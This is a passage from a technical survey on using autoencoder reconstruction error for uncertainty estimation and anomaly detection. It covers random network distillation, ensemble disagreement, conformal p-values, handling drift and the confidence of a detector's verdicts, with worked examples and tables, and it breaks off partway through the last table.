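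Other researchers' tests rely on the same expectation. *Uncertainty Quantification for Regression using Proper Scoring Rules* (2025) describes it as common intuition that epistemic uncertainty is higher far from the training distribution, and checks whether its measures behave this way. *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk* (2026) sorts data into five shells by Mahalanobis distance from the mean. In one scenario, the training data excludes the outermost shell, so epistemic uncertainty should rise there.

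*Draining Fictitious Knots* (2026) proposes a direct measure, the share of sampled directions in which uncertainty rises as one moves away from the nearest training point. PCA's error in the diagonal example would score very well, because it increases with any move away from a training point except one exactly along the diagonal. Yet (0.5, −0.5) and (10, 9) have the same error at very different distances from the training data, so an estimate can rise in almost every direction and still be a poor guide to which of two inputs is further from the data.

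There are also good reasons to doubt that uncertainty should depend on distance alone. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their argument assumes worst-case labels and classes with quite different meanings. For example, if a classifier trained to recognise trucks is shown a pickup truck, giving every class the same probability would ignore useful information from its training.

Uncertainty can depend as much on an input's direction from the training data as on its distance. *JUCAL* (2026) suggests more uncertainty for an input that departs from the data at right angles to a trend than for an equally distant input that continues the trend. It adds that uncertainty shouldn't be minimal even along the trend, because trends don't always continue. PCA's error is consistent with the first point, since it is larger across the diagonal than along it, but not with the second, since it stays at zero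 along the diagonal.

Uncertainty can also be substantial close to the data. *Quantifying Out-of-Training Uncertainty* describes a model of a sine curve that is uncertain at the peaks and troughs, where the curve bends sharply, even though the training points there are fairly dense. Young constructs a case in which adding data increases uncertainty. Two possible mechanisms behave identically between −3 and 3, where all the training inputs lie, but differ outside that range. Young measures the uncertainty about the value at 4 that comes from not knowing which mechanism is right. This uncertainty rose from 0.0115 with 2 training points to 0.0145 with 32. Adding points can never move the nearest one further away, so no function of that distance alone could show this increase.

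Bayesian neural networks don't automatically become uncertain far from their data either. They treat the network's weights as uncertain and start from a prior distribution over them. *Noise Contrastive Priors for Functional Uncertainty* (Hafner, Tran and colleagues, 2018) points out that the usual priors only weakly constrain the functions the network computes, which can behave in unexpected ways outside the training distribution. The paper therefore adds noise to training inputs and trains the network to give high uncertainty for these noisy inputs. The push-and-pull loss applies a similar idea to reconstruction error.

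### Random network distillation

Researchers can prove that the error measures uncertainty in one method, random network distillation, which Burda and colleagues introduced in 2019. It uses two networks of the same design. The target network has random weights that never change. The predictor network learns to copy the target's outputs on the training inputs, and its squared error on a new input is the uncertainty estimate. The target's outputs have no meaning in themselves, but the predictor can learn them only where it has data.

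Zanger, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Equivalence of Random Network Distillation, Deep Ensembles, and Bayesian Inference*, relate this error to the variance of a deep ensemble. An ensemble of this kind consists of several networks that learn the same task from different random starting weights, and its variance is the spread of their predictions. The proof uses a known result about infinitely wide networks. If f₀ is the function that such a network computes before training, X are the training inputs and Y their labels, then after training it computes

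f(x) = f₀(x) − a(x) · [f₀(X) − Y]

The weights a(x) determine how strongly a correction at each training input affects the output at x. They depend on the network's design and the training inputs, but not on the random initialization. All members of the ensemble are trained on the same labels Y, so their outputs at x differ only in the term f₀(x) − a(x) · f₀(X).

For random network distillation, let e₀ be the difference between the predictor and the target before training. The labels are now the target's own outputs, and the error after training is

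error(x) = e₀(x) − a(x) · e₀(X)

This has the same form, but e₀ is the difference between two independent random functions, so its variance is twice that of f₀. Half the expected squared error therefore equals the ensemble's variance. The factor of two doesn't affect how inputs rank, and Zanger and colleagues include it in their detailed theorem but omit it from the summary of their result.

For example, suppose there is one training input, and the starting functions have variance 1 both there and at a new input. Their values at the two inputs have a correlation of 0.6, and a(x) is also 0.6. The ensemble's variance at the new input is then 1 − 2 · 0.6 · 0.6 + 0.6², or 0.64, and the expected squared error is twice that, 1.28.

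People usually give both networks many outputs and average the squared errors. Zanger and colleagues prove that the outputs of an infinitely wide network are independent, so half the average over K outputs has the same distribution as the variance of an ensemble of K + 1 networks. This halved average still differs from the true variance by chance, typically by a fraction √(2/K) of the true variance, which is about 45% with ten outputs and 6% with 512.

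An ensemble's variance generally differs from the uncertainty Bayesian inference would give. In Bayesian inference, one kernel describes both which functions are plausible before seeing data and how data at one input affect predictions at another. In a wide network, these roles belong to two different kernels, one determined by the random starting weights and the other by training with gradient descent. Zanger and colleagues remove the mismatch by constructing the random target from the gradients of the untrained predictor. Each error is then a random draw from the Bayesian distribution of possible functions, shifted to centre on zero. Adding the error to an estimate of the average prediction gives one plausible function.

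Ciosek, Fortuin and colleagues support the same idea in an earlier paper, *Conservative Uncertainty Estimation By Fitting Prior Networks*. They also train networks to match random functions drawn from a prior, and they prove that the resulting estimates never fall below the uncertainty of a hypothetical Bayesian method and shrink to zero as data accumulate. In a Gaussian process, the expected squared error can't be smaller than the remaining variance, because that is the error of the best possible guess at the random function.

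Zanger and colleagues tested their theory on small networks with ten training points and 5,000 test points. The gap between the errors and the ensemble variances shrank sharply as the networks got wider. However, the theory assumes a fixed dataset and training in infinitesimally small steps. It also leaves out feature learning, in which a network develops new internal representations of its inputs during training. It is an open question how far the equivalence holds for ordinary networks that learn features.

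Even an exact match with an ensemble is useful only if the ensemble measures uncertainty from lack of data, and Young argues that it often doesn't. For linear networks with more weights than training examples, the ensemble's variance is proportional to the square of the size of the starting weights, so doubling them quadruples the apparent uncertainty even with the same data. The variance matches the Bayesian answer only if the starting weights have the same spread as the prior. In this linear case, a different spread multiplies every variance by the same factor, so the ensemble still ranks inputs correctly but gives the wrong amounts of uncertainty.

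An ensemble can also agree when much is unknown. Machine B's output, for example, depends on a hidden switch that the records from machine A don't show. Networks that have learned from many such problems will all give B's output a probability of 50%, because that is the best prediction without knowing the switch. In Young's test of a slightly noisy version, disagreement among eight networks fell from 0.231 early in training to 0.00035 at the end, while the true epistemic uncertainty stayed at 0.368.

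### Does the result carry over to autoencoders?

Autoencoders and random network distillation both use the error of a network trained to match a target on the training data. But an autoencoder's target is its input, so the target function is the identity, which is neither random nor unknown.

The formula for wide networks makes it possible to work out the consequences. Suppose that every layer of an autoencoder is extremely wide, including the code, and that it reconstructs all the training data perfectly. Replacing the labels Y with the inputs X gives, for each feature,

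expected squared error = ensemble variance + [x − a(x) · X]²

The first term is the spread that random starting weights would cause among such autoencoders. It resembles epistemic uncertainty, and random network distillation isolates it. The second term measures how badly the training inputs, weighted by a(x), approximate the new input. It reflects how well this kind of network extrapolates the identity function.

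To see how much this term can matter, suppose a single feature has one training value, 5, and two new values, 4 and 6, and the kernel depends only on distance. Both new values are equally far from 5, so they have the same ensemble variance, 0.64, and the same weight, 0.6, as in the earlier example.

| New value | Average reconstruction | Ensemble variance | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
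| 4 | 3 | 0.64 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 3 | 0.64 | 9.64 |

The two values are equally far from the data and equally uncertain, but one has almost six times the error of the other. Subtracting 5 from all the values before training would give both an expected error of 1.64. The subtraction moves the zero point without adding information, so the difference in error can't have come from a difference in uncertainty.

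The extra term can also be misleadingly small. A random target has arbitrary values, so the predictor can match them at a new input only if the training data determine them. An autoencoder's target is its own input, so it can succeed by copying. For example, the plain autoencoder that Yamaç and colleagues tested on photographs reproduced strongly blurred images almost as accurately as clean ones. Because the identity function is especially simple, a network that extrapolates it well may still be unable to predict anything else about a new input, such as whether a machine with those sensor readings is about to fail.

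The assumption of perfect reconstruction usually fails too. A target network always gives the same output for the same input, so a sufficiently flexible predictor can match it exactly on the training data. An autoencoder with a narrow code, however, still makes errors on familiar inputs. In the example with a quiet and a noisy sensor, the expected squared errors stay at 0.01 and 1 however many readings we collect, but an estimate of epistemic uncertainty should approach zero for both sensors as we collect more. A narrow code also breaks the assumption that every layer is wide, so the formula doesn't apply to most autoencoders in use.

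The theorem therefore doesn't justify treating an autoencoder's error as a measure of epistemic uncertainty. The linear case at the start of this section does, but only for predictions that are known to depend linearly on the input. Somebody who wants the guarantee for wide networks can train a random network distillation model on the same data, without labels.

### Disagreement between several autoencoders

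Another way to separate uncertainty from the rest of the error is to train several autoencoders and compare their reconstructions. If M networks return x̂₁, …, x̂_M and their average is x̄, then

average of ‖x − x̂ₘ‖² = ‖x − x̄‖² + average of ‖x̂ₘ − x̄‖²

The left-hand side is the average reconstruction error. The last term is the disagreement between the networks, which can never exceed that average. For an input with the single value 10 and two networks, the possibilities include:

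| Reconstructions | Average squared error | Squared error of the average | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 and 12 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| 5 and 5 | 25 | 25 | 0 |
| 10 and 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Disagreement has an advantage when the input contains ordinary noise. All the networks may return the same predictable value, so the noise increases the error but not the disagreement. But the networks may also all replace a defect with the same normal pattern, as they might in the middle row, and then only the error would reveal it. If all the networks copy an anomaly accurately, neither measure detects it. In the extreme case of PCA, which normally has only one best solution, ten models of the same data are identical and never disagree.

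The networks' disagreement can measure only some kinds of uncertainty, depending on how the networks differ. Haußmann and colleagues divide epistemic uncertainty into the effects of imperfect training, limited data, a wrong choice of model and a change in the data's source. Comparing networks with different starting weights mainly shows the effects of training, and comparing networks trained on different samples of the data can show the effects of limited data. If all the networks share an unsuitable design, their agreement doesn't reveal it.

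Park, Adosoglou and Pardalos (2020), in *Interpreting Rate-Distortion of Variational Autoencoder and Using Model Uncertainty for Anomaly Detection*, add model uncertainty to an anomaly score. They remark that reconstruction error lacks a theoretical foundation for detecting anomalies, and they remove the decoder. They train the encoder to give normal inputs codes that follow a standard Gaussian. At test time they run it several times with dropout, which switches off random units in each run, and average how far the codes are from that Gaussian.

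This average includes disagreement between runs. If one entry of the code has the mean μ in a given run, it contributes μ²/2 to the score, apart from terms that don't depend on μ. If μ is 1 in one run and 3 in another, the average contribution is (0.5 + 4.5)/2 = 2.5. The average of the two means, 2, would contribute 2, and the other 0.5 is half the variance between the runs. An input can therefore have a high score because its code is unusual or because the runs give it different codes.

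An autoencoder trained for long enough can pull nearby inputs towards individual training examples. Dias Da Cruz, Taetz and colleagues use this to estimate uncertainty in *Autoencoder Attractors for Uncertainty Estimation*. They run the network 20 times with dropout, feeding each reconstruction back in once, and a small classifier labels the resulting code. A familiar image should end up near examples of the same class every time, while an unfamiliar one may end up near different classes. They measure uncertainty as the entropy of the average class probabilities, which is high when the runs disagree.

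This worked better than an ensemble of ten ordinary classifiers on visually complex images, such as traffic signs and car interiors, but worse on simple ones. When the familiar data were handwritten digits and the unfamiliar data were characters from other alphabets, its ROC-AUC was 0.644, compared with 0.955 for the ensemble. The runs may have agreed on the wrong digit because a stroke from another alphabet can look like part of a digit, but Dias Da Cruz and colleagues leave the explanation to later work. The method also needs class labels, which many anomaly detection problems lack. A later section covers Bayesian autoencoders, which instead use disagreement to judge how reliable a detector's decision is.

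### A direct comparison on a simulated lander

*OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) compared reconstruction error with ensemble disagreement on simulated landings of a small spacecraft. A trained controller flew the craft, and eight detectors learned from 30 normal runs. The benchmark then introduced nine kinds of fault, including noisy sensors, delayed readings and a stuck engine control, with 20 runs for each. Every run lasted up to 500 steps, and the fault began at step 166.

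They compared each score after the fault with the score from a normal run at the same step. This matters because some scores drift over time even when nothing is wrong. On normal runs, ensemble disagreement tended to be higher in the later part, so comparing the later part with the earlier part gave an ROC-AUC between 0.64 and 0.68 even though there was no fault. Reconstruction error did not drift upward, and its ROC-AUC was 0.457.

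The table shows averages over the nine faults for six of the detectors. The third column gives the share of normal steps that a detector would flag if its threshold were low enough to catch 95% of the faulty steps. The delay is the time to the first alarm at each detector's own threshold, with a maximum of 334 steps.

| Detector | ROC-AUC | False alarms at 95% detection | Delay in steps |
|---|---|---|---|
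| Smallest prediction error in an ensemble | 0.874 | 37.8% | 271.9 |
| Statistics of recent readings | 0.839 | 38.4% | 49.2 |
| Estimated density | 0.730 | 60.9% | 163.1 |
| Ensemble disagreement | 0.720 | 64.2% | 131.6 |
| Autoencoder reconstruction error | 0.705 | 66.8% | 130.3 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.649 | 74.3% | 108.9 |

Disagreement did slightly better than reconstruction error on ranking and false alarms, and their delays were almost equal. Neither was the best detector for any of the nine faults. The test used one simulated task, one controller and 20 runs per fault, so these small differences don't establish which is better. The ensemble's networks predicted the craft's next state, so the comparison doesn't show how well disagreement among autoencoders would have done.

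The best-ranking detector also used an ensemble that predicts the next state, but it scored the difference between the actual next state and the closest of many sampled predictions. Suppose a fault makes an engine push harder than usual. The craft's current state and the controller's command may both resemble the training data, so the networks would all predict similar next states. Only comparing those predictions with the actual next state reveals the fault. Disagreement among the networks doesn't depend on the actual next state, just as the variance of a Gaussian process doesn't depend on the observed values. The two ensembles also differed in design, so the difference in scoring may not explain the whole gap between 0.874 and 0.720. Still, a good measure of epistemic uncertainty can be a poor fault detector, because a fault can occur in conditions that the training data cover well.

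## Turning the error into a false-alarm rate or a probability

A reconstruction error has no probabilistic meaning by itself. An error of 0.002 was among the largest for Suzuki's stellar spectra, while even the best-reconstructed training image in one of Bouman and Heskes's digit experiments had an error of 8.47. The error's size depends on the units, the number of features, whether one sums or averages over them, and how well the network trained. To interpret an error, one must compare it with the errors of inputs known to be normal.

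### Conversions based on training errors

Yong and Brintrup describe several ways to compare an input's reconstruction error with the errors on the training examples. Each estimates the share of normal inputs with a smaller error.

Min-max scaling subtracts the smallest training error from the new error and divides by the range of the training errors, which amounts to assuming that errors are spread evenly across that range. Another option is to fit a Gaussian or exponential distribution to the training errors and calculate how much of it lies below the new error. The empirical rank is the fraction of training errors that are no larger than the new one, and it requires no assumption about the shape of the distribution.

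Yong and Brintrup also try a rescaling that Kriegel and colleagues proposed. If F(e) is the estimated share of errors up to e, and m is the average training error, the rescaled value is

max(0, [F(e) − F(m)] / [1 − F(m)])

so any error up to the average gets a zero.

Suppose 100 training errors range from 0.2 to 2.2, with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.3. Ninety-five of the errors are at most 1.6, and 60 are at most 1. A new input has an error of 1.6.

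| Conversion | Value | Rescaled value |
|---|---|---|
| Min-max scaling | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| Exponential fit | 0.80 | 0.45 |
| Gaussian fit | 0.98 | 0.95 |
| Empirical rank | 0.95 | 0.88 |

The same error from the same network can therefore become anything from 0.45 to 0.98. Min-max scaling is the most fragile because it depends on only two training examples. If the largest training error were 20.2 instead of 2.2, its score would drop from 0.70 to 0.07.

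A fitted distribution uses all the training errors, but it can be badly wrong about large errors, which matter most for a threshold. Suppose the errors follow an exponential distribution with mean 1, and somebody fits a Gaussian to them. The Gaussian's threshold for 1% false alarms is 3.33, but 3.6% of normal inputs exceed it. Its threshold for 0.1% false alarms is 4.09, but 1.7% of normal inputs exceed it, which is 17 times the intended rate.

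Yong and Brintrup call the converted value an anomaly probability and consider 0.5 or above a reasonable threshold. But if the value is an empirical rank, 0.5 means only that half of the training errors are smaller, so this threshold would flag about half of all normal inputs. With a Gaussian fit and the rescaling, it would flag about a quarter. Their main purpose is to find doubtful verdicts, and the next section covers how the choice of conversion affects this search.

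All these conversions are also biased because they use the training errors. Training adjusts the network to make those errors small, so new normal inputs tend to have larger ones. In the extreme case, a network memorises its training examples and reconstructs them perfectly. Any new input with a nonzero error then ranks above the whole training set, however ordinary it is.

### The conformal p-value

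The remedy is to set aside some normal examples that play no part in training. Hennhöfer, Kirsch and Preisach (2026), in *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python*, describe how to use them. The trained network scores n held-out normal examples, and a new input gets the conformal p-value

p = (1 + number of held-out errors at least as large as the new one) / (n + 1)

A small p-value means that few normal inputs have such a large error. If the user flags every input with a p-value of at most α, a normal input causes a false alarm with probability at most α.

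The proof assumes that the held-out examples and the new input are exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally likely. This is true if they are independent draws from the same distribution. If no two errors are equal, the numerator of p is the new error's rank among all n + 1 errors, counting from the largest, because it counts the larger errors plus one for the new error itself. By exchangeability, the new error is equally likely to have any of the n + 1 ranks, so the p-value is equally likely to be 1/(n + 1), 2/(n + 1) and so on up to 1. The chance that it is at most α therefore cannot exceed α. Ties can only make the p-value larger, so they cannot add false alarms.

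With 99 held-out errors, the possible p-values are 0.01, 0.02 and so on, up to 1. If three held-out errors are at least as large as the new one, the p-value is 4/100, or 0.04, which is low enough to flag the input at a false-alarm rate of 5% but not at 1%. Without the ones in the formula, an error larger than all 99 would get a p-value of zero, although one normal input in 100 has such an error. A false-alarm rate of 0.1% would require at least 999 held-out errors, because 99 can't produce a p-value below 0.01.

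The proof holds however the detector calculates its score, whether from reconstruction error, distance in code space or a random number generator. But the network must stay fixed while it scores the held-out examples and the new input. Training errors can't replace the held-out errors, because the network has adapted to the training examples and not to the new input, so their errors aren't interchangeable.

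Holding out data leaves less for training. Hennhöfer and colleagues describe cross-validation as a compromise, in which several networks each train on most of the data and score the part left out of their training. This gives more errors to compare with but weakens the guarantee. Smoothing the held-out errors into a continuous curve allows p-values below 1/(n + 1), but removes the guarantee for finite data.

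Even the exact guarantee is an average over the held-out sets one might have drawn. With 99 held-out errors and α = 0.05, the detector flags anything above the fifth-largest. Once that threshold is fixed, its true false-alarm rate may be higher or lower than 5%. If errors vary continuously, about one held-out set of this size in eleven gives a rate above 8%. With 999 held-out errors, the rate would usually be between 3.6% and 6.4%.

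This matters to a company that calibrates once and then relies on the same threshold for years. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (Bates, Candès and colleagues, 2021) therefore derives larger p-values that are valid for, say, at least 90% of held-out sets, at every threshold at once. Because these p-values are larger, the detector catches fewer anomalies.

### From false alarms to the probability of an anomaly

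Controlling the false-alarm rate doesn't ensure that a detector catches anomalies. If the score is a random number, flagging every input with a p-value of 0.05 or less will flag about 5% of normal inputs and about 5% of anomalies.

A false-alarm rate of 1% doesn't make a flagged input 99% likely to be an anomaly. Suppose one input in 1,000 is anomalous, and the detector flags 80% of anomalies and 1% of normal inputs. Out of 100,000 inputs, it flags 80 of the 100 anomalies and 999 of the 99,900 normal inputs. Only about 7% of the 1,079 flagged inputs are anomalies.

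In general, if π is the share of anomalies among all inputs, t the share of anomalies caught and f the false-alarm rate, then

probability that a flagged input is anomalous = πt / [πt + (1 − π)f]

If one input in ten were anomalous, about 90% of the same detector's flags would be correct. We can estimate f from the errors on held-out normal data, but estimating π and t requires labelled anomalies or assumptions.

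You can control the false discovery rate, the average share of false alarms among the flagged inputs, without estimating π and t. The usual method, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, sorts the p-values of m inputs from smallest to largest, finds the largest k for which the k-th p-value is at most αk/m, where α is the target rate, and flags the k inputs with the smallest p-values. Bates and colleagues prove that this works for conformal p-values, even though they depend on the same held-out errors. Hennhöfer and colleagues used it on space shuttle data with a detector that isn't an autoencoder. With a target of 20%, false alarms made up 18% of the flags, and the detector caught 99% of the anomalies.

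The procedure can fail to find rare anomalies, however well the detector ranks them. *Beyond Validity* (Hennhöfer and Preisach, 2026) gives an example with 1,000 held-out errors, 1,000 new inputs and a target of 10%. The smallest possible p-value is 1/1,001, which meets the condition only if k is at least 10. If there are ten anomalies, all with larger errors than every normal input, the procedure finds them all. If there are only five, it can't flag anything unless at least five normal inputs also happen to have extremely small p-values. On average, it catches 3.1% of the anomalies in that case. With 1,999 held-out errors, five anomalies would be enough.

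The ROC-AUC is a poor guide to performance in this setting. Hennhöfer and Preisach show that detectors with the same ROC-AUC can differ by tens of percentage points in the share of anomalies they catch. Performance here depends on how many anomalies have larger errors than nearly all normal inputs, but the ROC-AUC also counts comparisons with the many normal inputs whose errors are far below the threshold.

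### When normal data change

A factory can plot p-values over time and treat any value below α as an alarm, as *Distribution-Free Process Monitoring with Conformal Prediction* (2025) proposes. The long-run false-alarm rate is then α, as long as normal operation doesn't change. But as bearings wear or the seasons change, new data may stop being exchangeable with the old. Suppose normal errors follow an exponential distribution and cold weather makes each one 50% larger. A threshold set for 5% false alarms in summer would give almost 14% in winter.

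Reweighting the held-out examples helps when only the mix of operating conditions has changed. Suppose a motor ran at full speed in 10% of the held-out data but now does so half the time. Each full-speed example gets a weight of 0.5/0.1 = 5, and each of the others gets 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56. To compute the p-value, one then adds up weights instead of counting examples. This is valid if the weights are correct and normal errors at each speed haven't changed. Hennhöfer and colleagues point out that reweighting can't correct for conditions missing from the held-out data, and that the guarantee is no longer exact when the weights are estimated.

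For gradual changes over time, Martinez Gil, O'Donncha and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Conformal Anomaly Detection with Time Series Foundation Models for Signal Monitoring*, compare each new error with past errors and learn how much weight each past error should have. If the weights w₁, …, wₙ lie between 0 and 1 and add up to W, the p-value is

p = (1 + total weight of past errors at least as large as the new one) / (1 + W)

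On normal data, calibrated p-values should be spread evenly between 0 and 1. After every ten readings, the method adjusts the weights to bring the latest p-values closer to an even spread. It also keeps W high enough to allow small p-values. For example, a p-value of 0.01 requires a W of at least 99.

An existing theorem limits the damage from drift:

false-alarm rate ≤ α + [w₁d₁ + … + wₙdₙ] / (1 + W)

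Here dᵢ measures, on a scale from 0 to 1, how much the distribution of the whole sequence changes when the new error and past error i swap places. If the data are exchangeable, every dᵢ is zero and the limit is α again. Otherwise, past errors that resemble the new one should get more weight. In practice the dᵢ are unknown, so the formula doesn't give a number for the false-alarm rate. It also assumes the weights are fixed in advance, while the method learns them from the data.

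Martinez Gil and colleagues tested the method on the errors of pretrained forecasting models, but the method could use reconstruction errors in the same way. The table gives averages over seven collections of time series for one of these models, Chronos. The calibration error measures the gap between the nominal and actual false-alarm rates.

| Conversion of the forecast errors | False-alarm rate | Calibration error |
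|---|---|---|
| Gaussian fit | 0.123 | 0.075 |
| Conformal p-value, fixed | 0.111 | 0.038 |
| Conformal p-value, adaptive | 0.077 | 0.025 |

They used labelled anomalies to pick the best threshold for each method, and the false-alarm rates varied greatly between collections. Still, the methods ranked in the same order by calibration error with the two other forecasting models they tried.

If a fault persists, the method soon adapts until it treats the faulty readings as normal and stops raising alarms. Martinez Gil and colleagues count this as an advantage because it reduces the number of alarms, but an operator who misses the early ones may get no more.

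Another option is to test for drift and recalibrate when it appears. Hennhöfer and colleagues do this with a running product that starts at 1. In one version, they multiply it by 0.5/√p for each new p-value p. A p-value of 0.25 leaves the product unchanged, a p-value of 1 halves it, and three p-values of 0.01 in a row raise it from 1 to 125. If the p-values are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1, the chance that the product ever reaches 100 is at most 1%. Comparing every input with the same held-out set makes the p-values dependent, so the 1% limit may not hold. *Optimal training-conditional regret for online conformal prediction* (2026) uses a similar strategy for predictions with a margin of error, calibrating them on the latest stretch of data without detected drift.

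### Testing inputs that the detector has picked

*Statistical Inference for Autoencoder-based Anomaly Detection after Representation Learning-based Domain Adaptation* tests whether each input in the flagged 5% really differs from the rest. An ordinary test would be misleading because the detector has already selected the most extreme inputs. In 64% of batches of 20 independent normal inputs, for example, the smallest p-value is below 0.05.

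Selective inference corrects for this by computing the p-value only among cases the detector would flag. Suppose a sensor's normal readings follow a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the detector flags readings above 2. About 2.3% of normal readings are above 2 and 1.4% are above 2.2, so 61% of flagged normal readings are at least 2.2. A reading of 2.2 therefore has a selective p-value of 0.61, compared with an ordinary p-value of 0.014. For a reading of 3.5, the selective p-value is 0.01.

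For an autoencoder, the hard part is working out which other data would have led to the same flags. The test statistic is the sum, over all features, of the absolute difference between the flagged input and the average unflagged input. The method varies this sum while holding the unrelated variation in the data fixed, which moves the whole batch along a straight line. A network of ReLUs is linear along such a line except where a unit switches on or off, so an algorithm can follow the line piece by piece and record the stretches where the detector flags the same inputs and each difference keeps its sign. The p-value comes from a Gaussian distribution restricted to those stretches.

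With a target of 5%, the selective test wrongly confirmed 5.0% of flagged normal inputs as anomalies in an experiment with 120 runs and 5.2% in one with 240 runs. An ordinary test wrongly confirmed 45% and 70%, respectively. These rates apply only to inputs that the detector has already flagged. If a whole batch is normal, the detector flags 5% of it and the selective test confirms about 5% of those, so about 0.25% of all inputs are wrongly confirmed as anomalies.

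In the simulations, the selective test also had higher power than the two other valid methods, meaning it confirmed a larger share of true anomalies, at all four anomaly sizes. One of these methods was the Bonferroni correction, which compensates for every set of inputs that the detector might have flagged. With 25 inputs, there are about 34 million such sets, so hardly any anomaly can pass. The other was a simpler selective test that considers only the piece of the line containing the observed data.

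Unlike the conformal p-value, the selective one assumes that the data are fixed values plus Gaussian noise whose size and correlations are known or estimated from separate data. Cao, Dang and Vo (2026), in *Post-Anomaly Detection Inference for Deep SVDD*, make the same assumption for a detector that flags inputs whose codes lie far from a fixed centre. Their test kept false positives near 5% on five tabular datasets and five kinds of image. They warn that its p-value isn't "a universal probability of anomaly", because it depends on the difference being tested. Both tests compare an input with an average, so a healthy patient of an uncommon type could get a small p-value just for differing from the average patient.

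### Confidence in 3D scene models

Models that reconstruct 3D scenes from photographs show how far a score can rank errors usefully and still have the wrong scale. They output a confidence C for each pixel, and other software uses it to decide which points to keep. Deng, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *A Calibration Audit of Confidence in Feed-Forward 3D Reconstruction Models*, checked this confidence in seven models on 13 datasets. The models learn it by minimising

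C · error − a · log C

where the error is the distance between the predicted and the true point, and a is a constant. For pixels with a given average error, the best C is a divided by that average. The confidence therefore implies an expected error of a/C, which can be compared with the real one.

Within an image, the implied and actual errors had a median rank correlation of 0.43, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation. The correlation was at least 0.10 in 166 of 168 combinations of model, dataset and output. But the size of the implied error was off by a median factor of 2.4. In most models the actual errors were larger than implied, and the gap was usually widest where confidence was highest. For one model, MASt3R, actual errors were about twice the implied size at low confidence and 15 times at the highest.

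When Deng and colleagues retrained the confidence output of one model, it became well calibrated on the training images but was still overconfident on held-out images, so insufficient training doesn't explain the overconfidence. An autoencoder calibrated on its training errors could also be overconfident on new data.

They then corrected the implied error by raising it to a power and multiplying it by a constant, which leaves the ranking unchanged. Fitting the power and the constant on the other 12 datasets reduced the median factor from 2.4 to 1.35, and fitting them on half the scenes of the same dataset reduced it to 1.11. With the second fit, ranges meant to contain 90% of the errors did so across a typical dataset. But in about two thirds of the held-out scenes, the share was more than five percentage points off, because the same confidence went with larger errors in some scenes than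 in others.

A conformal threshold for reconstruction error can hide similar differences. If five machines share one threshold and produce equal amounts of data, an overall false-alarm rate of 5% could mean 1% on four of them and 21% on the fifth.

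## How sure the detector is of its own verdict

A false-alarm rate describes a detector's behaviour over many inputs, while anomaly uncertainty concerns the verdict on a single one.

When two autoencoders of the same design are run on a bearing, doubt about the verdict depends mainly on how close their errors are to the threshold, rather than on how far apart the errors are. Suppose the threshold is 1. If a badly damaged bearing has errors of 90 and 110, both networks flag it despite the difference of 20. A slightly worn bearing with errors of 0.9 and 1.1 gets opposite verdicts, although the errors are almost equal.

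A detector that measures the uncertainty of its verdicts can abstain from the uncertain ones and leave them to a person. In *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection with Rejection*, Perini and Davis (2023) explain that it should abstain only near the threshold, because a detector that abstained on any input unlike its training data, as some classifiers do, would abstain on the anomalies it is meant to flag.

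### Would the verdict survive new training data?

*Quantifying the Confidence of Anomaly Detectors in Their Example-Wise Predictions* (Perini, Vercruyssen and Davis, 2020) defines confidence as the chance that the detector would give an input the same verdict if it were trained on another training set drawn from the same source. The method estimates this chance without retraining, using only the rank of the input's anomaly score.

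Suppose t of the n training scores are no larger than the new one. The estimated chance that another score from the same source is no larger is

p = (1 + t)/(2 + n)

The added 1 and 2 come from treating every value of p as equally likely beforehand. They keep the estimate away from 0 and 1.

The method assumes that the user sets the threshold so that the detector flags the k highest training scores, where k is the expected number of anomalies in the training data. The detector then flags a new input if fewer than k training scores exceed it. In a redrawn training set, each score exceeds it with probability 1 − p, so

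chance of a flag = sum over i from 0 to k − 1 of C(n, i) · (1 − p)ⁱ · pⁿ⁻ⁱ

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i of the n scores. For a flagged input, this chance is the confidence in the verdict. For an input classified as normal, the confidence is one minus this chance. With 100 training examples and k = 5, the results are:

| Training scores no larger than the new one | Verdict | Chance of a flag | Confidence |
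|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | normal | 1% | 99% |
| 95 | normal | 29% | 71% |
| 96 | anomaly | 45% | 45% |
| 98 | anomaly | 83% | 83% |
| 100 | anomaly | 99.7% | 99.7% |

The confidence of 45% means that slightly more than half of redrawn training sets would reverse the verdict. It falls below 50% only because of the added 1 and 2, which lower p from 0.96 to 0.951. More data narrows the range in which the verdict is doubtful. With 10,000 training examples and the same share of anomalies, an input that outranks 96% of them would almost certainly be flagged again.

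The method gives an odd answer when all the training data are normal, as they usually are for an autoencoder. The threshold is then the largest training score, and the chance of a flag is pⁿ. For an input that scores higher than every training example, this is

[(1 + n)/(2 + n)]ⁿ

which approaches 1/e, or about 37%, as n grows. Perini and colleagues explain that a larger training set is also more likely to contain a rare normal example with a very high score. But because the method uses only ranks, an error a thousand times larger than any in training gets the same 37% as one that barely exceeds them all.

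They tested the method on 21 datasets with three detectors, none of them an autoencoder. They retrained each detector 1,000 times on random parts of the training data and recorded how often each test input got the same verdict. On average, the estimated confidence matched these frequencies better than eight alternatives did. However, the best of these alternatives treated every verdict as certain. Its mean squared difference from the observed frequencies was 0.027, compared with 0.020 for the new method. Most verdicts must therefore have been stable, and the method matters mainly for the few inputs near the threshold.

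A stable verdict can still be wrong. In the diagonal example, PCA would reconstruct (10, 10) perfectly after training on any new sample from the same line, so the method would assign high confidence to the verdict that this point is normal.

### Combining several autoencoders

Yong and Brintrup also account for differences between networks. Their Bayesian autoencoder uses several plausible sets of weights instead of one. The simplest version trains ten autoencoders from different random starting weights and penalises each one for moving too far from its own set of random values. Two other versions draw 100 sets of weights from one trained model, one by switching off random units and the other by learning a distribution for each weight.

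Each network reconstructs the input and compares the error with its training errors, using one of the conversions from the previous section. This gives an anomaly probability p for each network. If the average of these probabilities is at least 0.5, the input counts as an anomaly.

The uncertainty comes from treating the verdict as a yes-or-no outcome, which has variance p(1 − p) if the probability of "yes" is p. The total variance over all the networks is

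total uncertainty = average of p(1 − p) + variance of p

Suppose three networks give probabilities of 0.90, 0.95 and 1.00:

| Network | p | p(1 − p) | Squared distance of p from 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
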